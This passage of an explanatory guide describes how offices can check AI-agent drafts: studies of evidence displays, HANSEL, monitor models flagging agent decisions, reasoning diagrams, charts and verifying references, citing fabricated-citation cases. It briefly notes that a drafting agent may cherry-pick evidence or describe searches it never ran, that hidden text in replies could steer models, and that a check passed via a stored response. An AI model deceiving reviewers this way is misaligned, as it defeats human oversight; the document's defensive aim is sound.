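| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
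|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, which is too few to establish a clear ranking. Each design also had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier errors. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first study.

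Participants' written comments are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the pool report could show that the agent read the replies, counted them and compared them with the budget. These steps sound sensible even if the count is wrong. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other designs made the answer seem more certain than the evidence justified.

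But people took over two minutes longer per task with the specification, and they went back to the original trace more often because they had lost track of how the agent got from one step to the next. They narrowly ranked the specification first overall, although the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace slightly ahead.

### The final interface and its effect sizes

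The third study tested a combined design on 12 new people. The design kept the full trace and added highlights, links to the live websites, a short account of the agent's path, and a list of requirements and assumptions. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Clicking an item took the reviewer to the matching step and screenshot. Each person judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and had about five minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

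The results use Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of how much the measurements vary:

*g* = (average with the new interface − average with the old) / standard deviation × a correction for small samples

People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is about 0.66 standard deviations, or 0.65 with unrounded figures and the correction. The minus sign in the table means that the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the times followed a bell curve, an average time with the new interface would be faster than about 74% of times with the old one.

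| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the person found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when the person missed the error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

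The intervals are wide. Even the faster error finding could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The accuracy result is consistent with either a large improvement or a moderate decline.

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary trace or the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, because people wrongly rejected two of them with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. In this sample, the new interface would not have helped an office stop more false statements from going out.

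The most worrying result is that people who missed an error felt more than a point surer of themselves on a seven-point scale. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the interval only just excludes zero and the calculation treats several answers from one person as if they came from different people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. This is plausible because the researchers added the ticks by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded that a requirement was met, the reviewer saw a tick.

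Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new design. A reviewer with 400 letters waiting would not have time to do that. On the other hand, software that generated the annotations would add its own mistakes.

### How HANSEL turns a log into evidence pages

HANSEL, the system by Zhang and colleagues, generates its evidence automatically. In one of their examples, an agent has to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on a listings website. The agent applies the student filter and sorts by price but searches Highland Park, a different city. Its answer is an address, which gives the reviewer no reason to suspect a mistake.

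HANSEL works in three steps after the agent has finished:

1. **Standardise the log.** Different agent systems store their logs in different formats. HANSEL converts each log into a list of steps, each with what the agent observed, its stated reasoning, its action and the web address.
2. **Extract the evidence.** HANSEL groups consecutive steps at the same address into pages. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the list of pages. It selects the pages needed to trace how the agent got the answer and copies exact snippets from them, such as a search term, a filter setting or a price.
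3. **Rebuild the pages.** HANSEL opens each selected page in a live browser window and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filters. It then highlights the snippets in red.

In the Detroit example, the reviewer sees "Highland Park" highlighted in the search box. Changing it to Detroit reruns the search with the student filter and price order still in place, so the reviewer can correct the answer as well as reject it.

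A live page works better for apartment hunting than for official records. If a department revises a table after the agent reads it, the rebuilt page will show the new figures, and the reviewer may blame the agent for a number that was right at the time. An office should save a copy of the page as the agent saw it and offer the live version beside it.

### What a missing page does to the reviewer

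Zhang and colleagues compared HANSEL's selections with the pages that two researchers had marked by hand in the 96 logs. HANSEL selected 227 pages, of which the researchers had marked about 182 (80.2% precision). It missed about 29 of the 211 pages they had marked (86.3% recall). Of the 532 snippets it extracted, 84% were both visible on the page and relevant. Some of the others came from the agent's reasoning and did not appear on the page.

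An unnecessary page costs the reviewer a little time. A missing page can cause more trouble, depending on whether the reviewer notices the gap.

An empty evidence display warns the reviewer that a statement may have no source. For example, one agent was asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a Philadelphia museum and answered from what the model had learned in training, without using any web page. But the display could also be empty because HANSEL failed to select a good source that the agent had read, so the reviewer should open the full trace before rejecting the statement.

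A display that omits only one of several pages may look complete. Suppose the pool report states that the closure would save £200,000 a year. The panel shows the budget page with that figure but omits a later page with the cost of ending the staff contracts. The agent used both pages, but the reviewer sees that the figure matches its source and moves on.

The recall figure also leaves out failed searches, abandoned plans and blocked pages, which a reviewer might need. HANSEL's instructions tell the model to drop them, and the researchers left them out of their own list too. This removes clutter in a shopping task, but in a policy report a failed search may be the only sign that the agent looked for evidence about disabled swimmers and found none. An office that adapts HANSEL should change this rule and list failed searches separately.

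### Fourteen people using HANSEL

Zhang and colleagues then tested HANSEL with 14 people recruited through a research university. Each person handled eight web tasks, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display of the answer and source links. Participants had access to the full log with both displays. They had up to five minutes to accept or correct each answer from the agent, and half of the answers were wrong.

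In the 88 attempts that people completed correctly, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with source links. The saving was similar, about 45 seconds, when the researchers analyzed all 112 attempts, including the incorrect ones. People also reported less effort with HANSEL, and in half of the correct HANSEL attempts they never needed an outside browser.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
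|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 75% | 82% |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89% | 96% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, 19 out of 28 final answers were correct with one display and 17 out of 28 with the other. With either display, about a third of the agent's wrong answers led to a wrong final answer.

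Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy, as it did in the Microsoft study for people who missed errors. Some participants used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mostly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, without looking closely at whether it had taken them correctly. An office testing an evidence display should therefore not rely on a survey of its reviewers' confidence.

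HANSEL has stronger evidence of saving time, because its saving is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), while the Microsoft study's intervals for time include zero. But finding a filter setting on a shopping site is much simpler than deciding whether a study supports a claim about public health. The reviewers also knew that a researcher was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual.

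### Choosing which of the agent's decisions to show

An agent that drafts a long report may make hundreds of small decisions, and a full list would be as tiring to read as the trace. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues tested whether a second model, the monitor, can pick out the decisions a person should check. They looked for choices that affect the goal, break a requirement or change what a result means. One of their examples is an agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis. In the pool case, dropping replies without a postcode might be sensible, but it would change whose views the report represents.

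They tested eight models on software projects, with 100 examples for each of three tasks:

- find behaviour in a program that its incomplete instructions never asked for
- find places where a program departs from its instructions although its existing tests pass
- read a real conversation between a user and a coding agent, cut off just before the user objected, and identify the decision that prompted the objection

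The last task comes closest to reviewing a draft. Given the raw conversation, the best models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of examples. Sun and colleagues then used fixed rules, without a language model, to organise the same material into an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. The graph groups each request with the agent's actions and response, and links every item to its original place in the log. All eight models did better with the graph, and the best reached 61%.

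A monitor also has to avoid false alarms. Sun and colleagues tested three of the models on 50 conversations with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. The last two columns of the table apply the models' rates with the graph to an invented batch of 100 drafts, ten of which contain such a decision.

| Monitor | Decisions detected | False alarms | Useful alerts per 100 drafts | False alerts per 100 drafts |
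|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 9 | 76 |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 6 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 5 | 14 |

Luna's 94% is high, but Luna raises an alert for almost everything. GLM-5.3 misses nearly half of the decisions and still produces almost three false alerts for every useful one. Neither could replace a person's reading of an important report.

The same three models had access to the necessary evidence in every failure that Sun and colleagues traced in the conversation task, but they did not identify which decision mattered. Better storage and retrieval would not have helped in those cases.

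A coding agent ran each of five example jobs twice, once with a review process based on the graph and once without. In one job, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier. Without the review process, it chose a setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut the share of relevant cases found from 100% to 33%. With the process, it asked the user which measure mattered more before choosing. In another job, a check of an outside service had passed only because the software reused a stored response, and the review process made the agent disclose this. A drafting agent could make the same mistake by "confirming" a current regulation from an old copy.

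Sun and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate known failures, so the cases do not show how often the process works. The researchers also did not test human reviewers. For now, an office would do better to write its own short list of decisions that an agent must always report. Such a list, which would have covered the aquarium price, could include excluding records, estimating a missing figure, changing a definition and choosing between conflicting sources.

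### When the agent that wrote the draft picks the evidence

In the simplest design, the drafting agent supplies its own evidence, but it may select passages to fit the sentence it has already written. To back a claim that residents support the closure, the agent can find ten supportive replies among 1,200 and quote each one accurately. It may also describe a search that it never ran.

A separate extractor that reads the saved log, as HANSEL's does, removes some of this danger. If other software records every step, the drafting agent cannot leave an unfavourable page out of the log, and the extractor can show the search the agent ran, including the wrong city. Ordinary software can then check that each quoted passage appears word for word in the saved source, which would catch an invented quotation without relying on a model's judgement.

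But the extractor can only choose from what the drafting agent collected. If the agent never searched for replies about the hoist, no extractor will find them in the log. HANSEL's extractor also receives the agent's answer and looks for the pages that led to it, so if the search was one-sided, the evidence it extracts will tend to be one-sided too. Under its instructions, the evidence need not prove the answer correct.

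The two models may also share weaknesses. Hidden text in a consultation response could influence both, and if both misread a technical term the same way, the panel would confirm the mistake. Using a different model as the extractor might reduce this risk, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare extractors, so their study does not show by how much.

A second search is a better remedy for one-sided evidence. It should start from the original question and the full collection of replies, without access to the draft's conclusion, and look for anything that would change the answer. The panel should also let the reviewer open the full trace and the original files.

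### An evidence panel for one sentence

An interactive report is a page, generated with the draft, where the reviewer can open sources, follow steps and filter data. Its basic unit could be a panel that opens when the reviewer clicks a sentence. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for questions about research papers, splits each answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence. Splitting claims this way suits policy reports because a single sentence in them often combines a well-supported claim with a doubtful one.

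The panel also needs labels for how well the evidence supports each statement. A prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, uses five: supported, partly supported, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. The prompt separates whether the cited source supports a claim from whether the claim is true, and it does not count a failure to open a source as a contradiction.

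The invented panel below is for this sentence in the pool report: "Closing the pool would leave 90 wheelchair users without a pool they can use."

| Part of the panel | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Claim still open: no other pool is usable | **Insufficient material.** The 90 replies state that no other pool has a hoist. The agent found no independent confirmation. |
| Searches without a result | Eastfield pool: the accessibility page does not mention a hoist. Northgate pool: the page failed to load. |
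| Evidence against | Reply 802 mentions a portable hoist at Northgate. [Open reply] |
| Assumptions | "Other pool" means within ten miles. Each reply comes from a different person. All 90 people need a hoist to swim. |
| Claim with support: 90 wheelchair users raised the hoist | **Supported.** [Open the 90 replies, filtered from the file saved on 3 March] |
| Further material | [Open the full trace] [Open all 1,200 replies] |
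| Reviewer's entry | Result of the check, name, date and any change to the sentence |

The unconfirmed claim is listed first because reviewers may stop reading after a few reassuring items. The labels are words instead of green ticks, and "supported" applies to one claim, not to the whole sentence. The reviewer can see that nobody has confirmed whether Northgate has a hoist, and a phone call would settle it. Until someone calls, the sentence could say that 90 wheelchair users told the council no other pool has a hoist, which the replies support.

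A panel like this for every sentence would again give the reviewer too much to read. An office could require one for figures, legal claims, statements about what a group of people think, and anything the recommendation depends on. Background sentences could keep a simple link to the source passage. Some arguments and datasets are easier to follow in a diagram or chart, but the reviewer still needs a set procedure for checking the citations behind them.

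Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose four measures for research agents that an office could apply to its panels: how many claims have evidence attached, how often that evidence supports the claim, whether conflicting evidence is visible, and how much effort an audit takes. The paper does not test how reviewers perform. The measures need to be read together, because an agent could attach a source to every sentence in the pool report and still leave the reviewer to find the portable hoist by reading 1,200 replies.

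## Showing reasoning and data in interactive diagrams and charts

An evidence panel helps a reviewer check a single claim, but some errors lie in how claims fit together. A reviewer could confirm that every number behind the pool report's saving of £200,000 a year has a sound source and still miss that the agent left out a cost. An interactive report can show the calculation as a diagram, a short program or text that the reviewer steps through.

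### From tagged steps to a page

An agent's reasoning usually starts as paragraphs of prose. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turn it into an interactive page in two stages. First, a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tags the parts of a solution as, for example, facts, formulas or calculations. A model then writes the page from the tagged solution and a template. The template fixes the layout, so pages of the same type look alike however the model worded the reasoning.

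With invented figures, the tags for the pool might look like this:

| Tag | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact | The pool costs £260,000 a year to run |
| Fact | Tickets bring in £60,000 a year |
| Fact | Ending the staff contracts would cost £150,000, once |
| Formula | Yearly saving = running cost − ticket income |
| Calculation | 260,000 − 60,000 = 200,000 |
| Variable | Yearly saving: £200,000 |

The same tags can produce three kinds of page:

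- **Step-through text** shows one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back.
- **A program** gives each step a line of simple code, beside a panel with the current value of each variable.
- **A graph** puts each value in a box and joins the boxes with arrows for the operations, such as a subtraction.

All three keep the original question and a short summary beside the explanation, and give each variable the same colour throughout.

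In a graph of the pool calculation, the box for the staff contracts would have no outgoing arrow, because the calculation never uses their cost. A reviewer would probably notice the missing arrow sooner than an unused sentence. But if the model never tagged the contracts as a fact, the graph would have no such box and would look complete.

### The study of 125 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the three formats against plain text. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four whose average times suggested guessing or distraction. Each student used one format, assigned at random, to check ten solutions to school mathematics problems with no time limit. Students marked each solution right or wrong and named the faulty step in any they marked wrong.

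| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Step-through text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Zhou and colleagues call the first column "error detection", although it also counts correct solutions that students accepted. Each interactive format did significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures. The evidence was strongest for the graph (p = 0.003 for judgements), while the advantage of the step-through text was only just significant (p = 0.047).

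Time did not differ significantly between plain text and any of the other formats. The paper reports a significant overall test for time, but with exactly the same test statistic as for judgements and for locating the step. Three different measures would almost never produce the same value, so this is probably a copying error.

The graph had no significant advantage over the other two interactive formats. It beat plain text by 12 points, while step-through text, which has no diagram, beat plain text by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the summary, the colours and the buttons, which are cheaper to build. Students rated the graph highest for understanding a solution and finding mistakes, but they found the program more engaging and preferred the step-through text for studying mathematics.

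### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, so someone who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, which is better than the average with the graph. The scores for locating the faulty step are more convincing because solutions had between four and seven steps, so a random guess would have found the faulty one at most a quarter of the time. The graph's lead over plain text was also larger on this measure, at 19 points.

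The researchers chose this mix so that each student could see nine kinds of error in 20 to 30 minutes. A balanced test would have needed 18 solutions, and they feared that students would lose concentration. The choice was sensible, but the mix produced only about 30 judgements of correct solutions per format, too few to show whether a graph makes people reject correct work.

An office would need to know that. In the invented office that sends 400 letters a day, 100 drafts contain an error and 300 are fine. If reviewers wrongly rejected 10% of those 300, the office would spend ten hours a day reworking 30 good letters. The students also had good reason to expect a mistake in the next solution, while a reviewer who has just read 20 good drafts does not.

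The result is also limited because the test problems were school mathematics. The students knew the subject, the page held everything they needed, and each wrong solution had a faulty step to find. The inserted errors included miscounts, wrong units, contradictions and missing steps. A summary that gives 64% instead of 53% contains a similar mistake, so a graph could well help there. It would help less with a misreported health survey, because the reviewer has to open the survey to see that a box in the graph is wrong. If the agent never read the replies from the wheelchair users, the graph would have no faulty step for the reviewer to find.

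### Why a graph helped and a flowchart did not

The flowchart that did worst in the Microsoft study showed the agent's main actions in order, while the graph in the mathematics study showed the calculation.

For the pool, a flowchart might show the steps "open budget → read staffing page → calculate saving", which gives a reviewer no figures to check. A graph of the calculation shows £260,000 and £60,000 leading to £200,000, so the reviewer can check the subtraction and ask why the contracts are missing.

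This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their tasks and participants, and only 12 people tried the flowchart. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it kept the reasoning the same and changed only its format. Some of the 204 participants saw the reasoning as text with headings and bullet points, and others saw it as an argument map, in which arrows show which statements support or oppose a conclusion. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning and could then change their answer. The reasoning was wrong for five questions.

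Half of the study used word puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. With the map, people followed wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often and corrected errors 13 points more often, but the map helped only on hard questions. The other half used visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing pattern in a grid. On these, the map made people correct errors 23 points less often and more likely to reject correct reasoning.

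Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the diagram fits the problem. In a word puzzle, each arrow stands for an inference that the reader can check. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to look at the shapes, and a map of statements about them gets in the way. Similar mismatches occur in government reports. An argument map could help a reviewer follow why a clause applies to a landlord, but the reviewer needs a geographic map to check a claim about which streets would flood.

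People were less satisfied with the argument map on the word puzzles, where it helped them, and more satisfied with it on the visual puzzles, where it harmed them. They also spent less time on the visual puzzles when they had the map, 28 seconds compared with 37 without it. An office that chose a display by reviewer vote could easily pick the wrong one.

On word puzzles, the map mainly helped people who said they enjoy thinking hard. Across the study, these people also became more inclined to reject correct reasoning when they used a map.

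The experiment did not include questions that involve weighing values, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. In a map of the pool report, an arrow marked "supports" might run from the £200,000 saving to "close the pool". That arrow represents a political choice, but it would look the same as the arrow from the budget to the saving, which represents arithmetic. The map should therefore stop at the evidence, or mark the arrow to "close the pool" as a decision and name the official who made it.

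### Following one error through the argument

After a reviewer finds a mistake, a graph can also show what else is wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a model's reasoning into sentences and links each conclusion to its premises. In one example, the model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts correctly. ReasonDiag checks the year by searching the web and checks the inference with a program for formal logic. The reviewer can see that the subtraction is valid but depends on a false date.

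The flags need checking too. Chen and colleagues wanted to miss as few errors as possible, so ReasonDiag marks a statement as a factual error if the sources it finds conflict or if it finds none. It would therefore flag a true figure from a council's unpublished accounts. The diagram could also be missing about one arrow in ten, since language models found 90% of the premises in the earlier research that the method comes from. ReasonDiag's user trial was a set of interviews with 16 people, which is much weaker evidence than the two controlled experiments.

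### Correcting the plan before the page exists

When a model writes an interactive page in one go, it makes many choices that nobody asked for, such as which replies a chart includes. The reviewer then has to find these choices in the finished page or its code. ViviDoc, a research system for interactive teaching material, produces an editable plan first. Tang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *ViviDoc*, call this plan a document specification. It divides the document into units, each with a summary, a description of the text and a four-part description of the interactive display:

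| Part | What it sets | Example from a lesson on π |
|---|---|---|
| State | The variables and their ranges | A slider sets the radius between 0.5 and 5; the software calculates the circumference and diameter |
| Render | What appears on the screen | A circle of that size, with the measurements beside it |
| Transition | What happens when the reader acts | Moving the slider changes the circle and the measurements |
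| Constraint | What should stay true | Circumference divided by diameter is always about 3.14 |

A person can edit this plan, choose a writing and display style, and later ask for changes in a chat. *Demonstrating ViviDoc* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the system, argues for review both before and after the code is written, because changes to the plan have the most effect and some problems become visible only on the finished page. An official could correct a range or remove a filter in the plan without reading any code.

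The plan improved the pages in automatic tests. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model, the score for interactive quality rose from 3.24 to 4.58 out of 5. A language model gave part of that score, but its ratings agreed fairly well with those of 12 people. Another 12 people made their own documents with ViviDoc and rated the control the plan gave them at 4.5 out of 5.

None of these tests measured whether the facts on the page were true or whether anyone caught a mistake. The system's own final check covers problems such as invalid page code and missing units. In a separate test, software operated the buttons and sliders and recorded whether anything changed, so a slider that changed a number to the wrong value would still pass. With Gemini 3 Flash, 92% of the buttons and sliders changed something, compared with 65% with Mistral Small, a smaller model.

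In a government review page, the constraint should be an arithmetic rule that the software can test, such as that every reply appears somewhere. A teacher can use a known result as the constraint, such as the ratio being π, and design the page so that students discover it. If an agent did the same with "most residents accept the closure", it would build a page to persuade the reader of that.

Designers at GOV.UK's AI Studio have explored how agents acting on behalf of members of the public could show their plans. Downs's *How might AI agents make work visible* describes visits to sessions at Citizens Advice, a charity, where advisers printed plans and laid them on the table for people to question. The team sketched an agent that would similarly set out its work as tasks, such as renewing a document. The user could open a task to see what it requires, its consequences and why the agent proposed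 it, then cancel it if necessary. A board would show which tasks were in progress and which were finished. Kowalczyk's follow-up, *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users*, describes giving a test agent a map of how government services relate, so that it could organise such tasks.

Downs presents these as design ideas, without test results. A drafting agent could show a similar list of tasks. An official who saw "search for hoists at Eastfield and Northgate" on the list before the agent started could add a third pool. Once the agent has finished, the list has the same weakness as the Microsoft flowchart, because a tick beside the search shows only that the agent ran it.

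### A chart the reviewer can correct

Consult's dashboard shows how often each theme appears in a consultation. Suppose the interactive report on the pool has a similar chart, and the reviewer can click a bar to open the replies it counts.

The reviewer opens "Longer journey", which has 311 replies, and reads: "I use a wheelchair. The bus to Eastfield is fine, but there's no hoist when I get there." The system has apparently put the reply in this group because it mentions a bus. The reviewer drags it to "No other pool has a hoist", and both bars change.

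| Theme | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Longer journey to another pool | 311 | 310 |
| The café would close | 140 | 140 |
| No other pool has a hoist | 89 | 90 |
| School swimming lessons would end | 60 | 60 |

Ordinary software should do the recounting, since a language model could get the sum wrong. The page should also mark every sentence in the draft that uses the old count, including the one about "89 wheelchair users". It should keep the original grouping and record who moved the reply, when and why. Otherwise an official could move replies out of an inconvenient group one at a time, and an auditor would see only the final chart.

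Some replies raise two objections, so the reviewer should be able to add a reply to a second theme without removing it from the first. The bars will then add up to more than the number of people who replied, and the page has to explain this.

The bar may still be wrong after the reviewer fixes one reply. If the reviewer opened 30 of the 311 replies at random and found one in the wrong place, the best estimate is that about ten of the 311 are misplaced, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to more than 50. A label beside the bar, such as "30 of 311 checked", would show the next reader how many replies the reviewer had checked.

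Opening a bar also helps a reviewer find only the replies that were wrongly included, not those that were wrongly left out. A reviewer who opened all 89 replies about the hoist would not have found the ninetieth, because it was in another group. The page therefore needs a search across all 1,200 replies, for words such as "hoist", "lifted" and "wheelchair", and a separate bar for replies without a theme.

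A specification for this chart could use ViviDoc's four parts:

| Part | Theme chart for the pool |
|---|---|
| State | All 1,200 replies, the themes of each, any filters, and a list of excluded replies with reasons |
| Render | One bar per theme, starting at zero, plus a bar for replies without a theme |
| Transition | Clicking a bar opens its replies; moving or adding a reply recounts the bars |
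| Constraint | Each of the 1,200 replies is in at least one bar or on the list of exclusions |

If the agent's plan had included a filter for replies with a postcode, an official could have removed the filter at this stage. If the filter had stayed in and dropped replies without listing them, the constraint would have caught it later.

### How charts and diagrams mislead

**Hidden exclusions** can reverse a result. In the consultation, 640 of the 1,200 people (53%) opposed the closure. Suppose the software drops 150 replies that have no postcode, 120 of them from opponents. The chart would then show 520 opponents among 1,050 people, or 49.5%, which is no longer a majority. A line above the chart should give the number of replies left out, with a link to open them.

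Merging or splitting categories can change the apparent priorities. If the agent merged 60 complaints about parking with the 90 replies about the hoist, "accessibility" would overtake the café, and a councillor might respond by adding parking spaces. If the agent split the 310 replies about longer journeys into bus fares, travel time and road safety, each bar might be shorter than the café's. The reviewer should be able to expand a merged bar and see the replies under the narrower themes.

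**Scales** exaggerate differences when an axis does not start at zero. The hoist has 90 replies and the café 140, so the hoist's bar should be about two thirds as long as the café's. If the axis starts at 50, the hoist's bar is less than half as long, and the bar for school lessons, which have 60 replies, is barely visible.

Polish can make people less critical. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared 1,209 Claude conversations that produced an artifact with 8,621 that did not. When Claude produced an artifact, users were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the reasoning (3.1 points). Axios' *Finish Line* (2026) summarised this as people questioning output less the more polished it is. The comparison does not support a claim that strong, because it did not sort artifacts by how polished they looked. Anthropic's *A discussion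 guide for the AI Fluency Index* acknowledges that people may also have checked the result after leaving the conversation.

In the Graphionale experiment, which used visual puzzles, people enjoyed the diagrams more, spent less time on them and made worse judgements. An agent can now add smooth animation and matching colours to a chart with very little extra work, even when the count it shows is wrong. An office could keep a chart plain and label it "unchecked" until a reviewer has opened the replies and the exclusions, and add the design afterwards.

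## Checking a draft and releasing the checked version

A label such as "unchecked" is useful only if the office has agreed what a reviewer must do before removing it. For a document with sources and figures, the reviewer can work through nine steps:

1. Fix the version.
2. List its checkable statements.
3. Confirm that every source exists.
4. Confirm that each source supports its statement.
5. Recalculate the numbers.
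6. Read the sources for what the draft omits.
7. Examine the inferences and recommendations.
8. Record the checks.
9. Release that version and no other.

Checking in this order saves work. Confirming that a source exists usually takes a few minutes, so a draft with invented sources can go back to its author before anyone spends hours reading the real ones. The recommendations come late because they depend on facts that the earlier steps may change.

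### A paragraph with three errors

This invented paragraph comes from the AI-drafted report on the pool:

> Closing the pool would save the council £200,000 a year (source A). After the one-off cost of £150,000 for ending the staff contracts (source B), the saving over five years would be £950,000. School swimming lessons would continue, because Eastfield pool has agreed to take them over (source C). Officials recommend closing the pool in April.

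Source A is the council's budget, source B is a memo from its personnel office, and source C is a letter from the manager of Eastfield pool. All three exist, so a reviewer who checked only for invented references would approve the paragraph.

### Fixing the version and listing the statements

The reviewer saves a numbered, read-only copy and checks only that copy. Colleagues who want to change the wording during the review add their changes to a list for the next version. Otherwise they could rewrite text the reviewer has already checked. In an interactive report, the reviewer also has to lock the data and filters behind each chart, because a new filter can change the numbers while the text stays the same.

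The reviewer then splits the text into statements that somebody can check:

| Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Closure would save £200,000 a year | Open the budget |
| Ending the contracts would cost £150,000, once | Open the memo |
| The saving over five years would be £950,000 | Recalculate |
| Eastfield has agreed to take over the lessons | Open the letter |
| Officials recommend closing in April | Ask which officials, and on what grounds |

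Matching references to statements can expose a bad reference list early. News24, a South African news site, found more than 100 fabricated references in a white paper on citizenship and immigration from the country's Department of Home Affairs. According to iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe*, the references appeared only in a list at the end and were never cited in the text. A reviewer who tried to match each one to a sentence would have noticed the problem without looking up any titles. The department argued that the false references did not materially affect its policy. That may well be true, since no sentence relied on them, but then the list only made the paper look better researched than it was.

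### Confirming that every source exists

South Africa's draft national AI policy had the same fault on a smaller scale but with greater consequences. Cabinet approved the draft, and the government published it for comment on 10 April 2026. Two weeks later, News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were made up.

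News24 checked whether each journal existed and had published the cited article, and in some cases asked the editor. It found no evidence that the *AI Policy Journal* exists. The *Journal of African Law* is real, but the article is not in the issue the policy cited. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* said the journal had never published the article, or anything by an author with the first surname listed in the reference.

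Some of the other references were submissions to the government, which academic databases would not normally list. A failed search therefore does not prove that a source is false, and the reviewer should ask whoever supplied the reference for a copy. According to Fraser Valley News Network's *Provincial Court of BC Issues Statement on Using AI in Court* (2026), the Provincial Court of British Columbia advises people who use AI for legal research to search for a case's name and citation separately, because AI sometimes gets one right and the other wrong.

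The South African department first said that the draft had "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. Within days, the minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing it. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reported that he called the failure more than a technical issue and said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. The formal withdrawal followed in a government gazette of 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

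Malatsi later told Parliament that his department had discovered the false references only after the press reported them. The department suspended two officials while it investigated and appointed an expert panel to authenticate the references, according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi had promised a new draft by March, almost a year after the first.

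Invented references have also appeared in documents from better-resourced institutions. iAfrica reviewed several cases in a separate article:

| Document | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| A 2025 threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Researchers found that 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect |
| The US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, 2025 | It cited studies that do not exist and mixed up authors and journals |
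| Deloitte's 2025 report for Australia's employment department | Academics alleged invented references and quotations, and Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had led to errors in the citations |
| Deloitte's 526-page healthcare report for Newfoundland and Labrador | It included false citations |

The Washington Post also found that some web addresses in the American report contained text that often indicates the use of ChatGPT. Searching a draft for such text takes seconds, but finding none doesn't prove that AI wasn't used.

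The White House called the errors "formatting issues" and published a revised version within hours. Deloitte also reissued both of its reports with corrected citations, and it refunded part of its fee in Australia. If a sentence cited a study that never existed, the reviewer needs to know where the claim came from before replacing the citation. Someone who starts with the sentence and searches for support will often find something that roughly fits. Unless the drafter can show what the claim was based on, it is safer to delete it and start again from the evidence.

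An office that buys a report should repeat the existence check when the report arrives. Alberta's Court of Appeal took a similar view when a lawyer who had banned AI at his firm filed a contractor's draft that cited invented cases. According to Canadian Lawyer's *ABCA says lawyer who banned firm from using AI tools responsible*, the court held that the lawyer whose name is on a document bears ultimate responsibility for its contents. The ruling applies to lawyers, but a ministry that publishes a consultant's report is in much the same position.

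### When a sample of references is enough

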